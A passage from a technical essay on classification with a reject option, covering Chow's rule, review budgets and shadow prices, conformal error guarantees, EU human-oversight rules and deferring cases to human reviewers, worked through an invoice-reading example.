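With two possible answers, p never exceeds 1/2, so a model gains nothing by withholding its answer unless d is below 1/2. With K possible answers the limit is 1 − 1/K, so a machine that distinguishes the ten digits could in theory gain by withholding at any d below 0.9. The limit may be lower in practice, because Wilson and colleagues found that a cleanly separated handwritten character usually has at most two plausible readings, in which case its error probability is rarely much above 1/2.

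### Trading errors for rejections

A lower threshold on p withholds more answers and lets fewer errors through. For the invoices, with d at 0.2, the possible trades are these:

| Withhold when p is above | Rejection rate | Errors as a share of all invoices | Errors removed per additional reading withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing) | 0% | 4.85% | | 48,500 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 3.90% | 0.95 | 41,000 |
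| 0.20 | 5% | 2.30% | 0.40 | 33,000 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.80% | 0.10 | 48,000 |
| 0 (everything) | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 200,000 |

The fourth column gives the number of errors removed per additional rejection, which equals the error probability of the next group to be withheld. The company should keep withholding answers as long as each additional rejection removes more than d errors, so here it should stop at a rejection rate of 5%.

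Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. Suppose that another rule also withholds 500 invoice readings, but gives one with p = 0.40 and withholds one with p = 0.10 instead. Swapping the two leaves the rejection rate unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.3. The proof requires correct probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule can lose its advantage when the probabilities contain errors. The theorem also applies when someone fixes the rejection rate in advance instead of a price.

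Chow's second paper on the subject, from 1970, showed that the rejection rates alone determine the error rate. Let R(y) be the share of cases with an error probability above y. With a threshold of t on the error probability, the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly is

E(t) = −∫ y dR(y), for y from 0 to t

For the invoices with t = 0.2, the integral is a sum over the two groups that the model answers: 0.01 × 80% + 0.10 × 15% = 2.3%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers. In a 1972 paper, Fukunaga and Kessell used the relation to estimate error rates from unlabelled cases. When they had to estimate the classifier's parameters from a sample, their estimates of the error rate were too low.

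Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on how often a two-class model that follows the rule will withhold its answer. Every withheld case has an error probability of at least d, so the rejection rate can't exceed the original error rate divided by d. The same reasoning works for any number of classes. For the invoices, the limit is 4.85%/0.2, or about 24%, while the true rejection rate is 5%. The limit is loose, but a company can calculate it from the model's overall error rate before designing a rejector.

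Wilson and colleagues instead plot errors as a share of accepted results only. If that curve is flat, the system is doing no better than rejecting results at random. Chow's error rate would fall even then, because a model that answers less often makes fewer errors in total.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for withholding an answer. In ambiguity rejection, the case lies in a region where the model can't distinguish between the possible answers. For example, a smudged digit on an invoice could be a 3 or an 8, and no amount of training data will settle which. Ambiguity can also arise because the model is too simple for the true pattern, and more data of the same kind won't fix that either. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke, a supplier switched to a new layout, or somebody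 constructed the case to cause an error.

Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs well but can miss unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model sorts factory parts by a single measurement. Good parts average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. At measurement x, the odds that the part is faulty are e^(2x − 2) to 1. At x = 1 the odds are even, and the model withholds its answer. At x = 10 they are about 66 million to 1, so the model answers "faulty" under any practical value of d. But a measurement of 10 is eight standard deviations from the average faulty part, so the gauge has probably failed or the part is of some third kind.

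Class probabilities are only relative. They must add up to 1 over the model's classes, so they compare those classes with one another and can't show that none of them fits. In Chow's formula, the likelihood of each character appears on both sides of the comparison, so making every likelihood a million times smaller wouldn't change the decision. Likewise, a machine that recognizes only the ten digits can mistake a letter B for an 8 with high confidence.

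Detecting novelty therefore takes a second measure, such as the distance from a case to the nearest training examples. Its threshold can't be derived from d, because a distance is not a probability of error. A company could label a sample of unusual cases to find out how often the model errs at various distances, but such cases are scarce.

### Separate, dependent and integrated rejectors

The rejector is the part of a system that decides whether to withhold an answer, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe three ways it can work. In one, a separate rejector examines each case before it reaches the predictor and passes on only the cases it accepts. This design works with any predictor, makes the reason for a rejection easy to see, and saves computation when the predictor needs a lot of it. But the rejector has no information about the predictor's mistakes, so in practice it is suited to rejecting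 novel cases and not ambiguous ones.

A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output. The standard example is Chow's rule, which compares the highest class probability with a threshold. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson compared a simple threshold of this sort with a second neural network that received all the character classifier's outputs and learned whether to accept its answer. Both methods can add a reject option to an existing model, but they are limited by the information in the predictor's scores.

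With an integrated rejector, withholding is one more output of the model itself, and a single training process shapes both the answers and the refusals. This can produce a better predictor, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a simple model must read 900 printed invoices and 100 handwritten ones, and that training can give it either of two settings:

| | Wrong on printed | Wrong on handwritten | Total errors | Cost with rejection at d = 0.1 |
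|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 5% | 20% | 65 | 45 + 10 = 55 |
| Setting B | 1% | 70% | 79 | 9 + 10 = 19 |

Training the predictor alone selects setting A, because it makes fewer errors. A rejector added later then withholds all the handwritten invoices, so the model's modest accuracy on handwriting is never used. Joint training selects setting B, which sacrifices accuracy on handwriting to read print much better. This helps because the model's capacity is limited. If the model could reach error rates of 1% on print and 20% on handwriting at once, joint training would bring no improvement here. The practical disadvantages of joint training are that the designer has to know the predictor well and may have to invent a new training method.

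### Rejection without class probabilities

Applying Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of a threshold the class probabilities fall on, not their exact values. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) build a method on this observation in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-Sensitive Classification*. The method uses Elkan's threshold, under which a case is labelled positive when its probability s of being positive is at least A/(A + B), where A is the cost of a false alarm and B is the cost of a miss.

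For two classes and a rejection cost d, they train two classifiers. The first has A = d and B = 1 − d, so ideally it labels a case positive when s is at least d. The second has A = 1 − d and B = d, so ideally it labels a case positive when s is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.2, the two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8. If both classifiers label an invoice fraudulent, s is at least 0.8 and the system answers "fraudulent". If neither does, s is below 0.2 and the system answers "genuine". If they disagree, s is at least 0.2 but below 0.8, and the system withholds its answer, as it would under Chow's rule.

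For more than two classes, the method trains one classifier per class to separate that class from all the others. Each classifier should respond only when its class has a probability above 1 − d. The system answers if exactly one classifier responds and otherwise withholds its answer. If none responds, no class is probable enough. If several respond, at least one must be wrong, because two classes can't both have a probability above 1/2.

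Each classifier has an easier task than estimating a probability, because it only has to be right about one threshold rather than accurate over the whole range. The designer also has more training objectives to choose from, including some that tolerate mislabelled examples better but don't produce probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues report that the method worked well in tests with clean labels, with noisy labels, and with labels for only some of the positive cases.

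This method is less flexible than applying a threshold to calibrated probabilities, because the value of d is built into the training. If a company's clerks become more expensive, it has to retrain the classifiers instead of just moving a threshold. The method also provides no p for an individual invoice, so the company can't set a stricter threshold for large sums without training another set of classifiers for them. It makes most sense where d is stable and good probabilities are hard to get.

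### One price for any fallback

People who build models often don't know who will use them or what staff those users will have. With the reject option, they can finish the model anyway. A vendor of invoice-reading software can publish the table of rejection and error rates, and each customer can use its own costs to choose the best row. A customer whose clerks re-enter withheld invoices at a cost of 20 each has a d of 0.2 and withholds 500 a day. Another customer uses the same model but asks the supplier to confirm the amount at a cost of 5, so it has a d of 0.05 and withholds 2,000 a day.

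The cost of withholding an answer can include the fallback's mistakes. If the clerks make a mistake on one in every hundred invoices they re-enter, each withheld reading costs 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 21, and d rises to 0.21. A single average works only if the clerks' error rate is about the same for every invoice, which it won't be if the invoices that are hard for the model are also hard for them.

When a model withholds its answer, something other than a person can handle the case. Hellman and Raviv describe rejection as "making no decision at all" and note that communication engineers call it an erasure. A receiver that can't identify a symbol can mark it as missing and leave another part of the system to repair it. The system can also collect more observations. Hellman and Raviv show that the rejection rate falls exponentially as the number of independent observations grows. A second scan of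 an invoice will help if dust on the scanner caused the doubt, but not if the ink has run, because both scans would have the same flaw.

Withholding an answer can also be a safe outcome. Chow describes a machine that never makes an error if the noise has known limits. It answers only when just one character could have produced the signal and rejects everything else. Real noise rarely has such limits, but a high threshold can come close to eliminating errors. The National Bureau of Standards mentions a reader at the Atlantic City Electric Company that rejected 2% of its input, and nobody had yet found an error in its output. A payment system can act on such output before anyone checks it, and delaying a payment by a day usually does less harm than paying ten times the right amount.

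### Putting a price on "cannot judge"

Critics object that a single constant d for the cost of a rejection hides everything that happens afterward. If nobody works out what the fallback costs, d is a guess, and people comparing models may leave it out, which amounts to setting it to zero.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, show what a zero price can do. They gave vision-language models, which answer questions about images, 2,021 pictures of power-line parts taken by drones. Of these, 766 showed a defect. The models could answer that a part was normal, that it was defective, or that they could not judge. Two versions of one model, InternVL3.5, behaved very differently:

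| | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts called normal | 0% | 63.3% |
| Defective parts not judged | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| Normal parts called defective | 70.1% | 0.6% |
| Normal parts not judged | 25.8% | 1.2% |

The smaller version appears never to miss a defect, but it left a fifth of them unjudged. Zhang and colleagues treat each abstention as a manual review and measure its cost in false alarms. If reviews cost nothing, the smaller version has the lower total cost whenever a missed defect costs more than 1.8 false alarms. If a review costs as much as a false alarm, that threshold rises to 2.7. For example, when a missed defect costs 2.2 false alarms, the smaller version costs 0.44 per picture and the larger one 0.53 if reviews cost nothing, but 0.67 and 0.55 if each review costs as much as a false alarm. Setting the review cost to zero also rewards abstention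 without limit, since a model that judged nothing would appear to have no cost.

The cost of a review decides which version to choose only within a fairly narrow range of relative costs for a missed defect, and the share of defective parts has a larger effect. In the test, 38% of the parts were defective, far more than on a real power line. At 1%, the smaller version is worth choosing only if a missed defect costs more than about 109 times as much as a false alarm when reviews are free, or 148 times as much when they are at full cost. The abstentions didn't come from anything like Chow's rule, because nobody had given the models a cost for abstaining. When Zhang and colleagues trained three of the models further on labelled pictures, the abstentions disappeared. No training example had "cannot judge" as its right answer, so the training did nothing to encourage that answer. An integrated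 rejector needs the cost of withholding in its training objective, or training may remove its tendency to abstain.

The study is a good reason to state d, the cost of withholding, and to derive it from what happens to a withheld case. It doesn't refute the theory, which doesn't require withholding to be free or d to be constant. Chow's 1957 losses allow the cost of a rejection to depend on the true character, and for the power lines it can likewise depend on whether the part is defective. Let s be the probability that a part is defective, and let a missed defect cost as much as ρ false alarms. If somebody reviews every unjudged part for a fixed fee, withholding costs that fee. If nobody does, an unjudged defect stays on the line and costs ρ, while an unjudged normal part costs nothing, so withholding costs sρ on average. Answering "normal" has the same average cost, so the model gains nothing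 by withholding its answer when nobody reviews the part.

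## The case for setting the threshold from a review budget or an error target

The inspection rule compares the error probability p with c/L, and Chow's rule compares it with the cost of withholding an answer. Both rules need a price for errors, and the people who must set it often can't agree. A company's accounts manager may think a wrong amount costs 30, while its auditor thinks 3,000. But both know that the clerks can check 500 invoices a day and that a contract allows at most 2% of the unchecked entries to be wrong. They could set the threshold from either number without agreeing on the price of an error.

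Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the costs of an error and a review are also hard to specify when they come in different physical units. For example, a missed tumour harms a patient, while a second reading takes a radiologist's time.

In the short run, a budget may even describe the cost of checking better than a price per check does. Once the company has scheduled enough clerks for 500 checks, the 500th costs almost nothing extra, and the 501st may be impossible that day at any price. c = 2 matters when the company decides how many clerks to employ. A budget also requires less of the model, since its scores only need to rank the invoices.

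### One rule for three problems

Franc and colleagues compare Chow's problem, which assigns a penalty to withholding an answer, with two problems that don't. In one, the model must release at least a given share of its outputs and make as few errors as possible among them. In the other, which Pietraszek proposed in 2005, the model must keep the error rate among released outputs within a given limit and release as many as possible.

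Franc and colleagues prove that the same form of rule solves all three problems. It releases every output with p below a cut-off, holds back every output with p above it, and releases a certain fraction of those exactly at the cut-off. When abstentions are capped, this follows from the swap in Chow's proof, which lowers the number of errors without changing coverage.

Suppose the company caps the error rate among released invoices at 2%. Each invoice with p = 0.01 is below the cap by 0.01, so releasing all 8,000 of them builds up an allowance of 80 errors. Releasing an invoice with p = 0.10 uses up 0.08 errors of that allowance, and releasing one with p = 0.40 uses up 0.38. To release as many invoices as possible, the company starts with those that use up the least, so it releases 80/0.08 = 1,000 of the 1,500 invoices with p = 0.10 and none of the more doubtful ones. On average, 180 of the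 9,000 released invoices are wrong, which is exactly 2%.

The cut-off here is 0.10, five times the 2% target. The target limits the average error rate, so low-risk invoices can offset riskier ones. A manager who applied the 2% limit to each invoice would inspect 2,000 invoices instead of 1,000.

A budget of 1,000 inspections a day leads to the same division. The clerks check the 100 invoices with p = 0.95, the 400 with p = 0.40 and 500 of the 1,500 with p = 0.10. They pick those 500 at random, so each of the 1,500 has a one-in-three chance of inspection. If they had to treat all 1,500 alike, they would either leave half of their budget unused or exceed it by 1,000 checks. A cap therefore requires randomisation when many outputs share the score at the cut-off. The cost-based rule also has its cut-off at 0.10 if a check costs 10, but it never needs to randomise, because it then makes no difference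 how many of the 1,500 the clerks check.

If scores vary continuously, almost no output lies exactly on the cut-off, so there are almost no ties to break at random. Ties matter more when a language model gives only a few distinct confidence scores, which was true of one of the systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested.

An error cap can require a lot of checking if the model is weak. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit. Let μ be the error rate over all outputs and α the cap. Even if every output that the model holds back is wrong, it must hold back at least this share:

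(μ − α)/(1 − α)

For the invoices, with μ = 4.85% and α = 2%, the lower limit is 2.9%, or 291 invoices. The company has to inspect 1,000 because its scores don't single out the wrong ones that well, and only about 305 of those it inspects contain an error. In one of Kotte's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from news text, so a 10% cap would require it to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs. A smaller model with an error rate of 42% would have to withhold at least 35.6%. An organisation can do this calculation from a labelled sample before it promises an error rate.

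Leaving a few cases undecided can sometimes improve accuracy enough to meet a strict error target. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) studies two classes whose measurements follow bell curves. A model can meet a strict target without abstaining only if the curves are at least a certain distance apart. The paper shows that if they are more than half that distance apart, the share of cases the model must leave undecided shrinks towards zero as the target gets stricter.

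### The price that a budget implies

Setting a review budget implicitly sets a price for each inspection. With 500 inspections a day, the clerks check the invoices with p = 0.40 and p = 0.95, and the total cost is 24,000. The cost-based rule would choose the same 500 invoices if c/L were between 0.10 and 0.40, or an inspection cost between 10 and 40 when L = 100. The company is therefore acting as if each inspection cost at least five times its real cost of 2.

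Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. For inspections, it is the expected loss that the next check would prevent:

| Inspections a day | p of the next invoice in line | Loss prevented by one more check | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 39,200 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 10 | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 12,000 |
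| 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 15,000 |

The company can test whether its budget is too small by comparing the third column with the real cost of a check. At 500 inspections, one more check costs 2 and prevents a loss of 10, so the company should pay for more checks. At 2,000 it should stop, because the next check would prevent a loss of only 1.

This test doesn't require agreement on L. The 501st check is worthwhile if an error costs more than 20, the cost of ten checks. A budget of 500 would be right only if an error cost between 5 and 20. The accounts manager puts the cost at 30 and the auditor at 3,000, so both should want a larger budget. They disagree only about whether to stop at 2,000 or to check everything.

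An error target also implies a price for each error, and that price can be too high. Suppose the company aims to catch 90% of all errors. Checking the 2,000 most doubtful invoices catches 405 of the 485 errors, or 84%. To catch another 31 or 32, the clerks must also check 3,150 of the safest invoices. This raises the total cost from 12,000 to 15,150 a day, and the extra checks are worthwhile only if an error costs at least 200.

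A fixed budget works worst when the model's quality changes. Suppose a large supplier adopts a new layout, and 1,000 invoices that used to have p = 0.01 now have p = 0.40. With 500 inspections, the company releases 1,000 invoices with p = 0.40 and loses 63,000 that day. The 2% error target would raise the number of inspections to 2,125. The cost-based rule would raise it to 3,000, for a total cost of 13,000. A company that can't arrange 3,000 checks at short notice can at least monitor the shadow price, which has risen from 10 to 40.

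### Spending the budget on errors that people can fix

When losses differ between outputs, the budget should go to those with the largest pL instead of the largest p. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add that a check achieves little if the reviewer can't correct the error. They rank answers by multiplying the risk of error by scores for how easily the evidence allows a correction and how severe the error would be, then dividing by the cost of the review.

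One test compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by review value on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by review value left 60.0%, the minimum possible, since 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. But ranking by review value selected about 102 errors that the evidence could correct, compared with 43 for ranking by risk.

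This result follows largely from the experiment's design. No people took part. Fixed rules decided which errors counted as correctable, mostly by type of error, and the ranking also scored correctability by type. The ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including every answer that claimed more than its evidence supported. Park and colleagues give no credit for finding an error that the rules can't correct, yet a real reviewer could discard such an answer, which is often better than releasing it. The formula is therefore more persuasive than the figures, and a company that uses it should count discarding an output as a way to fix it.

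### Accuracy, F1 and the review zone

The best use of a budget also depends on how an organisation measures success. Muric and Minton set two thresholds on s, the probability that an item is positive, and people review the items in between. If the aim is accuracy, the gain from reviewing an item is min(s, 1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.5. The budget should therefore go to the items closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores.

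Accuracy is a poor measure when positives are rare, because a model that labels every invoice genuine can be 99% accurate and find no fraud. Many teams use F1 instead. It combines precision, the share of positive labels that are right, with recall, the share of the actual positives that the system finds:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of positives the system labels correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. Correct negatives don't appear in the formula.

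The cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, a result that Muric and Minton take from a 2014 paper by Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of items labelled positive plus the number of actual positives. Labelling one more item positive adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2s to the numerator, where s is the item's probability of being positive. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4.

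We can use the same arithmetic to find the items that most need review. Below the cut-off, a review turns a miss into a hit with probability s, so the expected gain in F1 is proportional to s(2 − F1). Above it, a review removes a false alarm with probability 1 − s, so the expected gain is proportional to F1(1 − s). Both gains are largest at the cut-off, s = F1/2, where they are equal. If F1 is 0.8 and a team has enough reviewers for half of the score range, it should review items between 0.2 and 0.7 to improve F1, or between 0.25 and 0.75 to improve accuracy. The difference shrinks as the system improves, because F1/2 approaches 0.5.

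Maximising F1 also implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. By Elkan's formula, a cut-off of 0.4 is right when a miss costs 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. If the best F1 is only 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25 and the implied ratio is 3. A team that maximises F1 adopts such a ratio without choosing it, and the ratio changes whenever the model does.

Muric and Minton simulated the effect of different review budgets. In each run they drew 10,000 scores from a distribution with one peak near 0 and another near 1, and assumed that reviewers made no mistakes. They tested 900 pairs of thresholds, using 30 values for each threshold, and repeated each simulation 100 times. When the two peaks were equally large, reviewing 20% of the items gave an F1 of at most about 0.93, compared with the 0.88 or so that these scores would give without review. Reviewing more items brought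 smaller and smaller gains.

Muric and Minton also tried distributions in which one peak was larger. When most scores were near 1, the system needed little review, and when most were near 0, it needed much more. They attribute the difference to less confident predictions in the second case. But the parameters they describe make the two distributions mirror images, so the model is equally confident in both and labels about 88% of items correctly without review. F1 differs (about 0.91 in the first case and 0.82 in the second) because it ignores correct negatives. A team that measured accuracy would need the same amount of review in both cases.

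Another of their objectives, the number of correct decisions, counts only true positives, and the upper threshold cancels out of its formula. Taken literally, this would make labeling everything positive and reviewing nothing the best policy. They mention that a user can also count true negatives, and anyone applying the method to accuracy should do so.

Finally, they applied the method to their company's system for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. It reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. But they had no correct answers for the pairs, so they calculated F1 from the system's own probabilities. The result shows how much review the system would need if those probabilities were right, but it isn't evidence that they are.

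### A router with a 20% budget

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review budget in use at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. The task is to decide whether a picture satisfies the 11 rules for a product's main image. The router can send a picture to a cheap model, to the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on, or to a person. It estimates the probability that each version of the model will be right, and the probability that both will be wrong. It sends the picture to a person if neither version is likely enough to be right, or if the probability that both will be wrong is high enough.

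Lyu and colleagues tuned these two thresholds on 1,403 labelled pictures so that people would review less than 20%, then tested the router on another 1,405:

| Method | Accuracy | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 69.3% | 0% |
| Router based on the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| New router | 82.8% | 21.7% |

Review accounts for most of the improvement, partly because the test counts every reviewed picture as correct. The new router did send hard pictures to people. The model was right about only 39.7% of them without reasoning and 33.8% with it. But the new router was hardly better at picking hard cases than the simpler one. It sent 1.7 percentage points more pictures to people, and if half of these would otherwise have been wrong, they explain the whole difference in accuracy. Its clearer advantage was in reducing computation.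 It saved 66% of the tokens that reasoning on every picture would use, compared with 55% for the simpler router.

The overshoot from 20% to 21.7% is within the normal variation for a sample of this size. A threshold tuned on past data meets the budget only on average, so a team that can never exceed its budget has to rank the cases in each batch and review the most doubtful ones up to that limit.

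Lyu and colleagues set an explicit shadow price on reasoning, and the router uses reasoning only when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds that price. During training, the price rises when the router uses more than its reasoning budget and falls when it uses less. They set no shadow price on reviewers' time. With one, Wayfair could have compared the value of another review with a reviewer's wages.

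### Guarantees from a held-out sample

A company that has promised an error rate of 2% can't rely on the model's probabilities alone, because they may be wrong. Conformal methods can guarantee an error rate even then, by using a calibration sample of cases with known answers that the model didn't train on.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains the basic procedure for two labels. Suppose a company uses a model to sort invoices into genuine and fraudulent, and has a calibration sample of 999 invoices. The system scores how strange each one looks with its true label. When a new invoice arrives, the system provisionally labels it "genuine" and finds what share of the 1,000 invoices, including the new one, look at least as strange as the new one does. If the share is above a chosen level ε, such as 5%, the system keeps "genuine" as a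 possible answer. It then does the same for "fraudulent".

If the new invoice comes from the same source as the sample, its strangeness when paired with the true label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It is therefore among the strangest 5% only 5% of the time, so the set of possible answers contains the true one at least 95% of the time.

The set may contain one label, both or neither, and the system answers only when there is exactly one. Two labels mean the case is ambiguous, and an empty set means the case looks unlike both classes.

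The error rate among the answers is not ε, however. An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right. Of n invoices, about nε have sets that miss the true label. If n₀ of the sets are empty and n₁ have one label, the error rate among the answers is about

(nε − n₀)/n₁

If a company has 1,000 invoices and sets ε, the error rate for the prediction sets, to 5%, it should expect about 50 sets to miss the true label. If 10 sets are empty, they account for 10 of those errors. Dividing the other 40 by the 600 sets with one label gives an estimated error rate of 6.7% for single answers. The company can calculate this estimate without knowing the true labels of the new invoices, and then try other values of ε until the rate is acceptable. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several different formulas for this estimate, none of them quite right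 for the settings they studied. Ndaoud and colleagues also distinguish between sets that are right on average and single answers that are right.

A team may not find a setting that suits its review budget. In a test on chemical data with a simple classifier, at most about 40% of cases received a single label at any setting, so the system had to reject at least about 60%. The error guarantee is also weaker with one fixed calibration sample, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues therefore give a version of the guarantee for fixed samples, which holds with a stated probability.

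A language model can produce too many answers to test each one this way, so methods for such models usually calibrate a confidence threshold directly. Kotte starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, the procedure adds a safety margin for chance to the error rate among the sample outputs that pass the threshold. It stops when the sum exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that met the target.

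The margin can be larger than the error rate itself. Suppose that 2,000 sample readings pass the threshold and 20 of them, or 1%, are wrong. Hoeffding's bound, a standard formula, adds

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of readings that passed and δ is the tolerated probability that the guarantee is false. With δ = 0.1 the margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the upper limit is 3.7% and the 2% target fails. Bernstein's bound takes into account that rare errors vary little from sample to sample. It gives an upper limit of 1.9%, and the target passes on the same data.

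Kotte tried these methods on 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target, using open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. With strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, Bernstein's 72 and a third method 80. Most combinations that failed did so because the model made far more errors than the target allowed. Simpler thresholds without a guarantee missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. That is close to the 10% risk of failure that the guarantee permits, so on familiar data the main benefit of the guarantee is knowing the risk in advance.

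*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering (2026)* offers a lighter procedure for question answering. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the calibration sample grows very large.

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the sample. Technically, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new supplier, model or even prompt can violate this condition. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, 14 of 16 missed the target. A stricter monitor that received the right answers as it ran certified none of the 16. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends freezing the whole system before calibration and recalibrating after any change to the model or prompt.

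Recalibrating a threshold may use up more of the review budget. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tests a rule that flags citations whose source doesn't support the text. To guarantee that it catches 90% of them, the rule flags about 3% of cited sentences from one research assistant and 6% from another. The guarantee did not hold when the unsupported citations were harder to detect than those in the calibration sample. Recalibrating on harder cases restored the guarantee but sent more sentences to reviewers.

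Even a valid guarantee doesn't limit the chance that a particular output is wrong. With the 2% target, the company releases 1,000 invoices that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the guarantee still holds. The error rate within a group can also exceed the target. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) compares a single threshold for texts in many languages with a separate one for each. A single threshold can meet its target overall and miss it in one language, while separate thresholds guarantee the rate within every language. Separate thresholds also show how much review each language needs, but they require labelled examples in each. A company could set separate thresholds for its suppliers too, but only for those with enough past invoices to form a sample.

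### Reviews that the law requires

Sometimes the law requires people to check certain outputs. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. When a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, identifies someone, its user may not act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule applies even to matches that are almost certainly right, but it exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

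This duty doesn't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

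The rule requires two checks of every match that the user wants to act on, which amounts to a threshold of zero. The user can still use a confidence threshold to decide which matches to drop, since dropping a match requires no verification. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and override its outputs, with measures in proportion to the risk. It doesn't require them to check every output, so the user can still choose a threshold.

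Required reviews come out of the same budget as optional ones. Suppose a law required the invoice company to check 300 invoices that all have p = 0.01, and the company could still inspect only 500 invoices a day. The clerks would have 200 inspections left for the most doubtful invoices, and 300 with p = 0.40 would go out unchecked. The daily cost would rise from 24,000 to 35,700. The company should therefore subtract the required checks from its budget before it sets a threshold for the remaining invoices, and test again whether the budget is large enough.

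## The case for sending outputs where the reviewer does better than the model

A rule that ranks outputs by p, the probability that the model is wrong, picks the cases that are hard for the model, which may be just as hard for a person. If an invoice has faded until the total is barely legible, a clerk will mostly be guessing too, and could have spent the time correcting an easier error. To avoid this waste, the rule also needs an estimate, for each case, of the probability that the person would get it wrong.

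### Doctors and an algorithm reading the same photographs

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the two errors as separate functions of the case. The algorithm's error on case x is g(x). The human error is f(x, k), where k is the effort spent on the case, such as the number of doctors who look at it. A planner with B units of effort chooses a set S of cases to leave to the algorithm, and divides the effort among the remaining cases, T, to minimise

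Σ g(x), for x in S, + Σ f(x, kₓ), for x in T

Extra human effort, such as getting more opinions, reduces error more in some cases than in others. Suppose three doctors vote on a yes-or-no question. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong half the time, the majority is also wrong half the time, so the two extra opinions don't help.

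Finding the best division of effort would require knowing f for every case and every amount of effort. Raghu and colleagues simplify this by giving every case in T the same effort. Moving a case from the algorithm to the doctors then changes total error by f − g, so the planner can rank cases by f − g and automate those with the largest values.

Raghu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of the back of the eye, which show whether diabetes has damaged the retina and were used to decide whether the patient needed a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then agreed on a grade through discussion, which served as the right answer. The researchers trained one neural network to make the diagnosis and two smaller ones to predict how likely that network and the doctors were to be wrong on each photograph. They then automated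 various shares of the photographs and divided the available doctors' grades equally among the rest, with the majority deciding.

Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best combination of the two had an error rate of about 3.5%, even though the doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the gain came from automating some photographs, which left more doctors to review each of the others. The 3.5% was the best result after trying different automated shares on the test photographs, so a hospital that had to fix the share in advance should expect a slightly higher error rate.

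Ranking by the true difference in error, which nobody would know in practice, worked much better than ranking by the predicted difference. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better predictions of who will err may now help more than further improvements in diagnosis.

### The difference rule

Let h be the probability that the person's decision on a case would be wrong. The costs are the same as in the inspection rule with a residual error, except that h can differ from case to case: c + hL for sending the case to a person, and pL for releasing the model's output. Sending it is cheaper when

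(p − h)L > c

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same cost for deferring to the expert: a weight times the expert's error, plus a constant.

Two invoices arrive, with c = 2 and L = 100 as before. The first has faded, so p is 0.40, and a clerk would misread it with probability 0.39. The second has an unusual layout, so p is 0.10, but a clerk would misread it with probability 0.01.

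| Invoices sent to a clerk | Cost of checks | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Faded only | 2 | 49 | 51 |
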